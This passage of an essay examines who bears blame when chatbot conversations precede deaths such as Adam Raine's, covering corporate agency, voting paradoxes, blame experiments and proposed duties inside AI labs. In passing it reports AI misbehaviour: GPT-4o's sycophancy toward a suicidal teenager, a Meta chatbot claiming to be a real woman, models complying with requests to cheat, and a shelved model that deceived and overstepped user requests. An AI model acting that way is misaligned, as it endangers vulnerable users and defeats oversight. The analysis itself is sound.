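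Their excuse would not last long. If people have a billion conversations with the chatbot each week, a fault that appears in one in ten million will produce

1,000,000,000/10,000,000 = 100

such replies a week. Some of the people who receive them will complain, or show them to a friend, or post them online. Within days the lab has its warning sign, and anyone who then leaves the fault in place is to blame for later deaths in the ordinary way. A lab with no means of receiving such complaints might stay ignorant for longer, but it would be ignorant because it had not arranged to listen.

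## Can the company be to blame, or the model itself?

If no individual at a lab meets the conditions for blame, a dead user's family might still blame the lab itself, or the model that wrote the replies. The Raines are suing OpenAI as well as Sam Altman. OpenAI called the release of its sycophantic update "the wrong call", much as a person might admit a mistake. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a company really can make such mistakes and be to blame for them.

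### Companies as agents

Pettit argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), and with Christian List in *Group Agency* (2011), that a company can meet the same conditions for blame as a person. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) lists three conditions. The company must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgements. It must also have reasonable access to the information it needs, and enough freedom and control to choose.

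A company must be an agent before it can meet these conditions. List counts something as an agent if it has beliefs and goals of some sort and can pursue the goals in light of the beliefs. Economists explain what firms do in these terms, often without knowing what any particular manager thinks. List argues that if we cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have good reason to believe that it is one. He accepts that even a thermostat meets the definition, so whether a company can be blamed depends mostly on the three conditions.

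OpenAI seems to meet these conditions. It writes rules about how its model should treat people and revises them after criticism, and it restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day. It may also have had access to information that none of its staff had. Probably no employee read the self-harm flags that the Raines describe, but the company had collected them and could have assigned someone to review them.

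One of Pettit's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. The company escaped too, because the law required an individual to be found guilty before the company could be. Pettit would blame the company, but List warns that we cannot infer a company's guilt just because we would dislike a responsibility gap. Pettit also needs a reason to think that a decision can belong to the company and not simply to its members.

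### The launch committee

Suppose three people at a lab, A, B and C, decide whether to release a chatbot. The lab's rule is to release it if the tests were adequate and the remaining risk to users is tolerable. They vote on each question separately.

| | Were the tests adequate? | Is the risk tolerable? | Would this person launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
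| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The committee answers yes to both questions, so the lab launches the chatbot, although only A favoured the launch. If the members had voted directly on the launch, they would have rejected it.

Voting on the questions separately is useful because it gives the lab a stated reason for each decision, which later committees can apply. But a group that follows the majority on every connected question can contradict itself. Here the majority would hold that the tests were adequate, that the risk was tolerable, and that the lab should not launch, which breaks the lab's own rule. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes overrule most of its members on some question. Pettit and List conclude that the group's judgement is then its own, and that we cannot reduce it to its members' judgements.

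If a user dies, we could still blame A, who wanted the launch. But with a third requirement, the lab can launch a chatbot that no member wanted to launch. List gives the example of three judges who each reject one of three requirements for finding a defendant liable. Suppose the lab also requires a plan for users in crisis, and A thinks the plan is inadequate while B and C think it is fine. Each member now rejects one requirement, but every requirement passes by 2 to 1, so the lab launches the chatbot even though all three would have held it back.

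Pettit thinks that in a case like this the company may be to blame even though none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2018) disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They hold people responsible for an outcome if they can plan and tell right from wrong, if they helped cause it, and if they could have done something less likely to contribute to it. In the original vote, B could have answered that the tests were inadequate, although she believed they were fine. The lab would then have judged the tests inadequate by 2 to 1 and would not have launched. On this view, B and C each share responsibility for a launch they opposed.

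Pettit assumes that voting against one's real opinion is not a reasonable option, while Braham and van Hees think it can be. Pettit has a point when the group is a lab, because other staff need to know what B really thought of the tests. But B could have voted honestly and still pointed out, before the decision was final, that two of the three members opposed the launch. If she noticed this and kept quiet, she is at fault. If the members sent in their answers separately and never saw the totals, she has a good excuse, and whoever designed the procedure has more to explain.

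### Gaps or scattered responsibility

Braham and van Hees prove a limit on how far a better decision procedure could help a lab avoid the problem. Ideally, somebody would be responsible for every feature of the group's decision, so that there were no gaps. Responsibility also would not be scattered, meaning that everyone responsible for any feature would be responsible for the same ones. A procedure can guarantee both only if it has a dictator, meaning one person who can force any outcome.

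Their example of scattered responsibility is a committee that hires an economist, but a chatbot launch can follow the same pattern. Suppose the chair of a lab's committee votes to release a chatbot now to everyone, the second member votes to release it now to adults only, and the third votes to release it in autumn to everyone. The chair's vote breaks ties, so the lab releases it now to everyone. The second member is responsible for the early date, because she could have voted to wait, but not for letting minors in. The third is responsible for letting minors in but not for the early date, and the chair is responsible for both.

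If a 15-year-old then dies, each member will give his parents a different answer. This is untidy, but it accurately describes what each member did. Braham and van Hees also think scattered responsibility is better than gaps in responsibility, though scattering makes it harder to compare how responsible each person is.

The theorem covers only individuals, so it leaves open whether the company is responsible as well. It requires at least three possible outcomes, which excludes a simple vote on whether to launch. It assumes that a person might have to answer for any feature of an outcome, even a trivial one, although the proof does not use every feature. It also assumes that every alternative open to a person is reasonable. The theorem shows only that some combination of choices would produce a gap or scattered responsibility, and that combination may be rare. To excuse a particular death by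 citing the theorem, a lab would have to show that the actual votes had left a gap.

### Objections to blaming a company

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez denies that companies are moral agents. Jacobsen explains in a student thesis that, for Velasquez, an incorporated group is only a metaphor for a group of people. "OpenAI decided to launch" would then mean that certain people at OpenAI decided to. This reading works for many decisions, but it is hard to apply to the committee that launched a chatbot against the judgement of all three members. Velasquez could answer that "the committee decided" is short for what three people did under a rule that somebody wrote years earlier. That would correctly describe how the launch happened, but whoever wrote the rule may be long gone or blameless, while the company still uses the rule and can change it.

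It also seems odd to blame something that cannot feel guilty. List agrees that companies have no experiences, and so denies that they have rights except those that serve human interests, but he thinks blame requires only judgement, information and control. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that a company can have something that plays the same role as guilt. For instance, it can recognize that it did wrong and change its practices as a result. This is enough for a company to explain a death and make amends, but it is less satisfying to a parent who wants somebody to be sorry, because a company can express regret only through people, and they may have had nothing to do with the death.

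Thompson worried that blaming an organization lets the people in it hide. In principle it need not, since a manager is no less at fault when her company is also at fault. In practice, a company can pay a settlement before the family learns who made the decisions. But people can hide even more easily when the blame falls on "the committee" as a mere collection of people. Jiang and Naumov describe the usual way of blaming a collection, which is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together. Any two members of the launch committee could have guaranteed a delay by agreeing to vote no on the same question, but no member could have done so alone. There are three such pairs, so each member can blame the other two.

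A heavy fine can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as junior staff who lose their jobs. This is an objection to certain punishments more than to blame. List suggests restricting what a guilty company may do, either instead of fining it or in addition. A court order barring a company from offering romantic chatbots to minors would hurt far fewer bystanders than a fine that closed it down. Shareholders who profited from a reckless launch also have little right to complain about losing that profit. But a family should not rely on the company alone to make amends, because companies can fail. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

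### What is left for the staff and the chief executive

List compares a company's staff to the parts of a person's brain, which help to produce her actions without being the agent who acts. The comparison is imperfect because employees, unlike parts of a brain, can object or resign. List accepts that people can be individually responsible for the roles they knowingly and voluntarily play, whether as managers who carry out decisions, directors and owners who authorize them, or founders who design the organization that makes them. But he sees no reason why their individual responsibility should add up to the company's.

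A chief executive often plays all three roles. If Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, as the Raines allege, he is answerable for that decision and for what he knew when he made it. He is not automatically to blame for everything else the company did. A chief executive who had set up the launch committee might be at fault for its voting rule, especially if someone had warned him that the committee could approve a launch every member opposed. He could easily have added a final vote on the launch itself.

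An engineer who did her own work well can be blameless even if her company is to blame. She should still tell an inquiry what she knows, and she has no right to complain if the company spends money on the user's family that it might have spent on bonuses.

List and Pettit also think it can be useful to hold a company responsible before it is fully fit to be held responsible, just as parents sometimes treat a teenager as slightly more responsible than he is in the hope that he will become so. A company that expects blame for problems its staff overlook has a reason to have someone check for such problems. List would refuse companies a licence for dangerous work until they show that they are organized well enough to take responsibility for it.

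### Promises that nobody made

GPT-4o's message to Adam Raine, "I'm here for you", looked like a promise. Löhr thinks that such sentences create an unusual kind of responsibility gap. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sunday, you commit yourself to that being true, and you owe her an apology or an excuse if it is shut. If you promise to mow her lawn, you owe it to her and not to the public. We say that chatbots state and promise things because we have no other words for what they do. But these words imply that someone has taken on a commitment, and a chatbot does not seem able to take one on.

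Other philosophers regard the company as the real speaker. Löhr agrees in cases where the chatbot is only a way of dealing with the company. If you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he also imagines a future Alexa that spends a year learning its owner's habits. The owner asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to a cold dinner. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the device, which is still learning. Nobody at Amazon committed to cooking the dinner, so Löhr thinks no person or company is responsible for the broken commitment.

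He therefore concludes that either chatbots do not really speak, and we have no language for what they do, or we must broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. He prefers to broaden it.

Companies can be bound by more of a chatbot's promises than Löhr allows. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy did not allow this. When a Canadian tribunal heard the case in 2024, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate Moffatt, even though no employee had intended to make the offer.

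"I'm here for you" is a harder case, because OpenAI could not keep that promise by paying money. Löhr is right that nobody at the company had committed to being there for Adam. But OpenAI's staff had put a similar phrase, "I'm here to listen", into their sample answers for suicidal users. They may still have been at fault for teaching a product to write such things when no person had agreed to honor them.

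Löhr calls the wrongs he has in mind "relatively harmless" because chatbots do them through language. That may be true of minor harms, such as a cold dinner, but Thongbue Wongbandue died after a Meta chatbot told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not responsible for anything. A model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, and software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a reply begins "You could talk to", and the model gives a 70 per cent chance to "your mother", 29 per cent to "a doctor" and 1 per cent to "nobody". If a thousand users send the same message, about ten of them will get "nobody". Those ten get a different answer from everyone else because of a random number, and Keshet denies that the model chose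 to treat them differently. If the software always picked the likeliest fragment, everyone would get the same answer, but the model still would not have chosen it.

Keshet also argues that a responsible agent must commit itself to what it does, regard its actions as its own and be able to answer for them. This requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A woman who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" has such a thought, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C has no such thought, because the number means something only to the people who read it. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that models are like the thermometer, and that responsibility therefore stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions.

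The comparison also weakens Löhr's dilemma. We can say a thermometer "says" it is 22 degrees without supposing that it owes anybody the truth, so we may already have a way of describing what chatbots do.

Keshet is right that random sampling is not choice, but a system that makes choices could also contain some randomness, as human brains probably do. Keshet is wrong that developers do not use sampling in training, since in much of fine-tuning they sample a model's own answers and reward the better ones. The case therefore depends mostly on whether anything means something to a model. Functionalists, who think that a mind depends on how a system is organized and not on what it is made of, could say that things might mean something to some model. Keshet correctly replies that producing the right outputs does not establish that a system's states mean anything to it, but it does not establish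 that they mean nothing to it either.

Keshet's test also makes it difficult to blame companies. If a company has no experiences, it is hard to see how anything could mean something to OpenAI itself, rather than to its employees. List's conditions are less demanding, and he sees no reason in principle why a future robot could not meet them. So someone who follows Pettit and List in blaming companies cannot excuse models simply because they have no feelings.

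OpenAI and GPT-4o differ in other ways, however. OpenAI can investigate a death, pay compensation, and adopt a rule and still follow it months later, and the people who do this work understand the reasons for it. GPT-4o could write fluently about right and wrong and had stored notes about Adam, but it could not find out what happened to him after a conversation, change its own training or refuse to be released. Its tendency to flatter could also override the rules it had learned. It therefore falls well short of List's conditions on control and moral judgement. A system that pursued its own plans for months and could correct its own faults would come closer to meeting them.

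In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to be moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, Da Silva (2022) objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva adds that transferring liability fills a gap only by applying the ordinary rules about when groups are responsible. For a chatbot, transferring liability is much easier than building a moral agent, and it returns responsibility to the company.

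### What could blaming a model achieve?

People blame a wrongdoer partly to change how he behaves. OpenAI can change a model by retraining it, which works equally well whether or not anyone blames the model. People may also want the wrongdoer to suffer, but there is no good evidence that a model minds being withdrawn. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the withdrawal upset users who were attached to it. Or people may want the wrongdoer to admit what he did. A sycophantic chatbot will readily apologize to anyone who accuses it, even falsely, so its apology would mean very little to a grieving family.

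Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, ask in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than what it deserves. They compare AI to ships. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the claim, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize the money or software of an AI system that covered its own costs and kept operating after its owner was gone.

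Leibo and colleagues mainly have ownerless systems in mind, and the comparison suits those much better than it suits ChatGPT, whose owner is easy to find and sue. A court could still order OpenAI to withdraw a dangerous model, which would cost the company money and protect users, but the court would not need to treat the model as a culprit.

### How people divide the blame

People may blame a model even if it does not deserve blame, and then blame its makers or users less. Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart tested this in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021). They gave 347 participants a story in which an AI system risks poisoning people by using a new fertilizer. Participants were willing to blame the system, especially if they thought it knew about the risk. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame they shifted to it from its human user.

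People can apparently blame a human supervisor less without blaming the machine more. In 2019 Daniel Shank, Alyssa DeSanti and Timothy Maninger compared several ways of sharing a decision between a person and an AI system. Participants put less blame on a person who only monitored the AI than on one who decided alone or with the AI's advice, but they blamed the AI about equally in each arrangement.

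Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) ran two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human who did the same job. But they assigned more forward-looking responsibility to the human, which suggests that people can blame a machine and still expect humans to prevent the next mistake.

Unlike these researchers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2022) measured how people judge the company, in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. When an algorithm had discriminated, participants were less outraged than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The main reason was that they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. But a company can fail to test an algorithm properly even if the algorithm has no motive, so the participants probably blamed the company too little.

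All of this evidence comes from short written stories, and none of it concerns a death after months of conversation. A juror who had read a company's internal messages might react differently. But the results suggest that blaming an AI system can reduce the blame people place on its users, and that using an algorithm can protect the company behind it from blame. A company that advertises its chatbot as a friend with a mind of its own may therefore be blamed less when the chatbot does harm, even though the company chose to build and advertise it that way.

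## Which duties inside a lab would change what its staff do?

Somebody at OpenAI has to decide how ChatGPT will answer the next 16-year-old who writes that he wants to die, however people divide the blame for Adam Raine's death. A lab can assign that duty in advance, even to someone who joined after Adam died and bears no blame for his death.

### Duties for people who are not to blame

In *Responsibilities*, Goodin (1995) calls a duty of this kind a task-responsibility, as opposed to blame-responsibility for the past. A person with a task-responsibility must see to it that something happens, for example that a dog gets fed. She doesn't have to feed the dog herself, but she can't take credit if it is full only because it ate from the neighbours' bins. She must satisfy herself that some process will get the dog fed, check now and then that the process still works, and change it if it doesn't.

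Suppose OpenAI had given someone the task of making sure ChatGPT did not encourage suicide. On Goodin's account, she would have needed to have long conversations tested before the launch, to check regularly what the classifiers were flagging, and to have the authority to change the chatbot's settings.

Tasks also affect whom we blame later. In a case from Goodin's *Apportioning responsibilities* (1995), a mother neglects her child until it dies. The neighbours could see the neglect every day, while the public health visitor assigned to check on infants in the area never visited. The neighbours' silence probably did more to put the child at risk, but we hold the health visitor more responsible because finding such cases was her job. Goodin adds that people are less to blame if they were justifiably unsure whether a task was theirs. So if a lab leaves its staff's duties vague, they all have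 a better excuse.

The task has to be one that somebody can carry out. Adams (2014) points out in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that parents are responsible for getting their children fed, not just for trying. Nobody at a lab can ensure that no user ever dies by suicide. But people there can largely control whether the chatbot helps a user plan his death or tells him to hide his distress from his family.

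The political theorist Iris Marion Young gave another reason why blameless people can have duties. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she discusses clothes made in sweatshops. Shoppers, retailers and factory owners all take part in a process that harms the workers, though most of them break no accepted rule. On her "social connection model", everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to work together to change the process. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, their privilege (how much they benefit from it), their interest in changing it, and their collective ability (how easily they can act with others).

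On Young's account, a lab's executives and heads of product and safety bear responsibility because of their power. Shareholders and well-paid engineers bear it because of their privilege, including some who never worked on the chatbot. Bereaved families have the strongest interest in change, and Young thinks that victims share the responsibility too. That seems harsh, though many families have taken it on. The staff's collective ability can be considerable. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. They could have made a similar threat over safety testing.

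Young intended her model to supplement ordinary blame, so it doesn't excuse anyone who was careless. Its weakness is that it assigns no specific tasks to anyone in particular. In the undergraduate thesis *How to Rectify Structural Injustice*, Delva reports a general consensus among some philosophers that the model demands too much and gives too little guidance. Thompson similarly objects to blaming everyone for an organization's failures, because if everyone is responsible, "no one is likely to do anything about it".

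In *Government house utilitarianism*, Goodin argues that everyone shares a general duty to bring about good results, and that this can become a specific duty for particular people. If some people would do a job better, everyone has a duty to assign it to them, and everyone shares the blame if the arrangement fails. Young's four grounds are a reasonable guide to who at a lab should make these arrangements, but the lab still needs a list of names and tasks.

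### What people do when others share the decision

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether sharing a decision makes people behave worse. They offered participants, mostly students in Bonn, ten euros each to have a mouse killed. A laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice as surplus, but the participants learned this only afterwards. In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight without knowing what the others chose, and if any member took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

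The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 481 people, who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups, one selfish member was again enough to destroy everyone's donation. In some groups, members decided one at a time, each knowing what the earlier ones had done.

| How people decided | Took the money and let mice die | Kept the money from the charity, first round | Kept the money from the charity, second round |
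|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 46.0% | 39.7% | Almost unchanged |
| In groups of eight, all at once | 58.6% | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups of eight, one after another | Not tested | 72.1% | 86.3% |

Every group in the first experiment lost its mice. That result is less shocking than it sounds, because it would almost certainly have happened even if the groups had changed nobody's behaviour. If each of eight people spares the mice with a probability of 0.54, as those deciding alone did, the chance that all eight do so is

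0.54⁸ ≈ 0.007.

So the rule caused most of the harm, and the change in people's behaviour added to it. Under the opposite rule, where the mice die only if all eight members agree, the chance of their dying would be 0.586⁸, or about 1.4 per cent. But people might then rely on one another to refuse. If nine in ten took the money, assuming someone else would object, the chance would rise to 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Staff at a lab where anyone may object to a launch could rely on one another in the same way.

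The groups that decided in sequence resemble a lab more closely, because staff usually know what their colleagues have already done. About 32 per cent of people kept the money while the donation was still intact, compared with about 95 per cent once someone had destroyed it. An engineer who joins a project after the executives have announced its launch date may similarly feel that her objection can no longer make a difference.

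The participants in these experiments were strangers making anonymous choices for ten euros. Colleagues at a lab talk to one another and may care about their reputations, which could make them more careful, but they also have careers and shares to protect. The experiments are good evidence that people behave worse when they think their own choice won't matter, but they don't show how large the effect is in a company.

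Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied what happens when someone delegates a decision. In groups of four, one person could divide 20 points equally, or take nine, give nine to a partner and leave one each for the other two. That person could also let the partner decide. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

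People who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.27 points on average. Those who let the partner decide lost only 1.31 when the partner chose unfairly, while the partner lost 3.96. The share of deciders who delegated rose from 17 per cent when nobody could punish anyone to 56 per cent when punishment was possible. With punishment possible, delegating earned them more on average than either choice they could have made themselves. The pattern persisted when other participants played the game ten times.

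Blaming executives more harshly may therefore only make them hand risky decisions to someone below them, rather than make them more careful. In another version of the experiment, the deciders could leave the choice to a die. They lost 2.98 points if the roll led to the unfair outcome, which was less than for choosing unfairly themselves but far more than for delegating to a person. People did not accept chance as a complete excuse, and they might not accept it from a lab whose model picks its words partly at random.

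In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a program and could only set its goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit. At most about 16 per cent of them asked for full honesty. People cheated less when they had to write explicit rules for the program.

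The comparison with cheating is imperfect, because nobody at a lab trains a model in order to hurt users. But a manager who sets a target for daily users is also choosing a goal without saying how to reach it. She never has to tell anyone to flatter lonely people, and she might refuse to if asked.

Human assistants can also refuse. Scientific American reports that when the researchers asked for full cheating, the machines readily complied, while the humans often refused. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a lab that automates its training work should check whether it has lost the people who would have objected.

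### An owner who can stop a launch

The most valuable duty a lab could create would be to make one named person responsible for how its model behaves in conversations about self-harm, with the power to stop a launch. In the Raine case, that person could have stopped the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which went ahead without scored tests of long conversations. Because Adam began using ChatGPT four months after that release, the person would also have needed power over the model after launch, including whether memory stayed on for minors and what happened when a user was flagged for the twentieth time in a week.

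Thompson thinks that such overseers need both independence and knowledge, and that the two can conflict. Someone who has worked on ChatGPT for years hears about problems early, partly from friends, but she may have to stop those same friends' launch. It would help if her pay did not depend on how many people use the product and if she could take a dispute to the board. She would also need a deputy to take over if she failed, a kind of backup that Goodin compares to a godparent.

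OpenAI has some of these arrangements. In September 2024 it gave a board committee the power to delay a launch over safety concerns. Anthropic had created the post of responsible scaling officer a year earlier, though mainly to deal with catastrophic risks. After releasing a sycophantic update in April 2025, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception or flaws in a model's personality as reasons to block a launch.

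On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

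OpenAI had released the April 2025 update without any such test for sycophancy. In 2026 it had a standard, and it gave up a planned product when the model didn't meet it. This is strong evidence that a lab can stop a launch even when it loses a lot by doing so, but weaker evidence about what a lab would do for users in distress, because the reasons OpenAI gave were not about them. The public also doesn't know whether Jain could have stopped the launch alone or had to persuade Altman. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

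Britain has tried making named individuals responsible in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, every senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can fine or ban her.

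In a case similar to a chatbot launch, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them could not access their money. Five years later a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready before the move. Under the industry's older habits, he could have replied that the supplier had told him it was ready and that the board had approved the date.

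Regulators have brought few such cases, and much of the evidence that the regime works comes from surveys in which banks told their own regulator that managers had become more careful, which they had an obvious reason to say. The written statements are still useful without fines, because a manager who reads that she is responsible for a system will probably ask somebody about it. A lab that creates a similar post voluntarily can abolish it or appoint someone who never objects.

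### Signed reasons

A lab could also require whoever approves a change to its behaviour policy to sign a short statement of the reasons. This would have applied to two decisions about suicide in OpenAI's Model Spec: the May 2024 instruction that the model should not quit the conversation, and the February 2025 change that strengthened this to "never". The Raines believe OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged, but the company may instead have been worried about abandoning people in despair. A statement signed at the time would be much better evidence of its reasons than anything either side can say now.

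It might also have changed the rule. Someone who had to explain why the model should never leave such a conversation, and what could go wrong, might have noticed that the instruction had no end point. The requirement should cover the rewards used in training as well as the written rules. Köbis and colleagues' results suggest that people are less scrupulous when they choose a goal than when they spell out what they want, and the decision to give more weight to users' approval was a choice of goal.

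The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding enormous losses. Andrew Fastow, its finance chief, later said in an interview quoted by Falk and colleagues that if he had refused to take part, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Congress responded to the collapse with a 2002 law that requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company to certify its accounts personally and makes it a crime to knowingly certify false ones.

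Executives who have signed can still plead ignorance, though it is harder. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the law. Several former finance chiefs testified that he had known about a huge fraud, but he denied it and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many executives now collect signatures from the managers below them before they sign. This can bring problems to their attention, or it can let them shift blame to those managers, much as Bartling and Fischbacher's deciders shifted blame to their partners.

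A duty to give reasons would most often fail because a policy writer with forty changes to approve would paste in last month's reasons. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who reviewed research on accountability in 1999, found that having to justify a decision makes people think harder only if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already decided mostly defend themselves. A lab should therefore ask for reasons before the vote, and only for changes that affect dangerous situations. It could send those reasons to an outside clinician who is free to disagree.

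### Passing on a warning

A duty to escalate alarming cases to someone with more authority would not have helped Adam Raine if it had applied only to people who read flagged accounts, because probably nobody was reading his. It could have affected the earlier decision about what should happen after a high score. A lab that wants reviewers to escalate dangerous cases must first decide which cases they will see, such as those of users whose flags have been rising for weeks.

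The Tumbler Ridge case shows a different weakness. About a dozen of the lab's employees discussed an alarming user, and some reportedly wanted to tell the police, but management decided against it. The case had been escalated, so a better rule would cover what happens next. It would require the manager who receives such a case to record, within a day, the decision, the reasons for it and who made it. A reviewer who passed on everything she knew would have done her duty, and would not be to blame if the manager then did nothing.

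Reviewers who fear blame will pass on too much. Some idea of how much comes from Western Australia, which in 2009 began requiring doctors, teachers, police and some others to report suspected sexual abuse of children. Ben Mathews and colleagues compared the three years before the law with the four years after. Reports from these professions rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448. The share that investigators confirmed fell from about 24 to 13 per cent, but the number of confirmed cases roughly doubled, from 160 a year to 327.

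Whether a lab should accept a similar trade-off depends on what follows a report. Review by a trained colleague does a user little harm, even if six in seven reviews prove unnecessary, but a police visit can do a great deal. The duty to escalate should therefore require a colleague to review the case before anyone contacts the police.

Staff who object to a decision also need protection. The Raines allege that OpenAI's leaders overrode recommendations to delay GPT-4o for safety reasons, and this protection would have applied to staff who made them. The month GPT-4o launched, journalists revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Altman apologized and OpenAI dropped the condition. Nobody has shown that the condition silenced anyone who had doubts about GPT-4o, but an employee with most of her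 savings in those shares would have had a good reason to keep quiet.

British regulators have enforced this kind of protection against a chief executive. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague, though he kept his job. Protection is also of limited use if nobody has to respond to the concerns staff raise. The employees who thought the April 2025 update too flattering had a channel for discussing it, and OpenAI released the update anyway. The owner of the model's conduct should have to answer such objections in writing before a launch.

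Employees may have their own mistakes to report. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report errors to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not punish people for unintentional breaches they report within ten days, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An engineer who discovers that she set a classifier's threshold too high should have similar protection. Without it, she may quietly correct the threshold, and nobody would check which users the classifier missed.

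A lab should expect such a system to make its record look worse at first. When Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in hospitals in the 1990s, she found more reported errors in the units with more open leadership, most likely because nurses there hid fewer of them.

### A published review after each death

Reviews of earlier deaths might have helped Adam. Sewell Setzer had died fourteen months before Adam, and Pierre, the Belgian user of Chai, about two years before. If Character.AI and Chai Research had published careful accounts of what their chatbots wrote and which safeguards failed, OpenAI's staff could have read them before deciding how GPT-4o should treat a lonely teenager. Airlines learn from one another's crashes this way. A review of Adam's own death would have been relevant to OpenAI's later decision to keep GPT-4o available until February 2026.

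The most relevant evidence comes from mental health services. David While and colleagues (2012) studied suicides among patients in England and Wales between 1997 and 2006. In services that began to have staff from several professions review each suicide, the suicide rate fell by about a tenth, from 11.59 to 10.48 per 10,000 patients in contact with the service each year. The services were making other improvements during the same period, so the reviews may not explain the whole fall. A fall of that size among ChatGPT's users would still save a very large number of lives.

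A lab would not hear about most of its users' deaths, and it should not search for them by tracing everyone who stops writing to its model. It could review the deaths that a family, a coroner or a journalist reports to it. The family should decide whether their relative's words appear in public, and any published version of the review should leave out anything that could help another person to die.

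Lawyers will object that a frank review gives evidence to the other side. The University of Michigan's hospitals took that risk in 2001, when they began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that the monthly rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Lawsuits were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so candour may not have caused the drop, but it plainly did not cause a surge in claims. American law also keeps the official conclusions of air accident investigators out of civil trials, which makes it easier for investigators to be blunt.

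Reviews can be too gentle on individuals. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that naming people would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thinks this made the report less useful to later officials, who needed to know which failures came from an agency's structure and which from a particular person's mistakes. A lab's review could leave out the name of a reviewer who misjudged one message in a busy week, but it should name an executive who read a warning about long conversations and decided not to test them.

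### Scapegoats and defensive refusals

Naming an owner also gives executives a convenient person to dismiss. In a later version of the delegation game, the partner who received the decision could only choose between two unfair divisions, and the others still punished him for the result. Executives could give a junior manager the title of owner, refuse her the staff she asks for, and dismiss her after the next death. On Goodin's account, seeing to it that someone else does a job is itself a task, so the chief executive would have to see to it that the owner had enough people and real authority. If the owner asked in writing for a test and he refused, he would be the one to blame for its absence.

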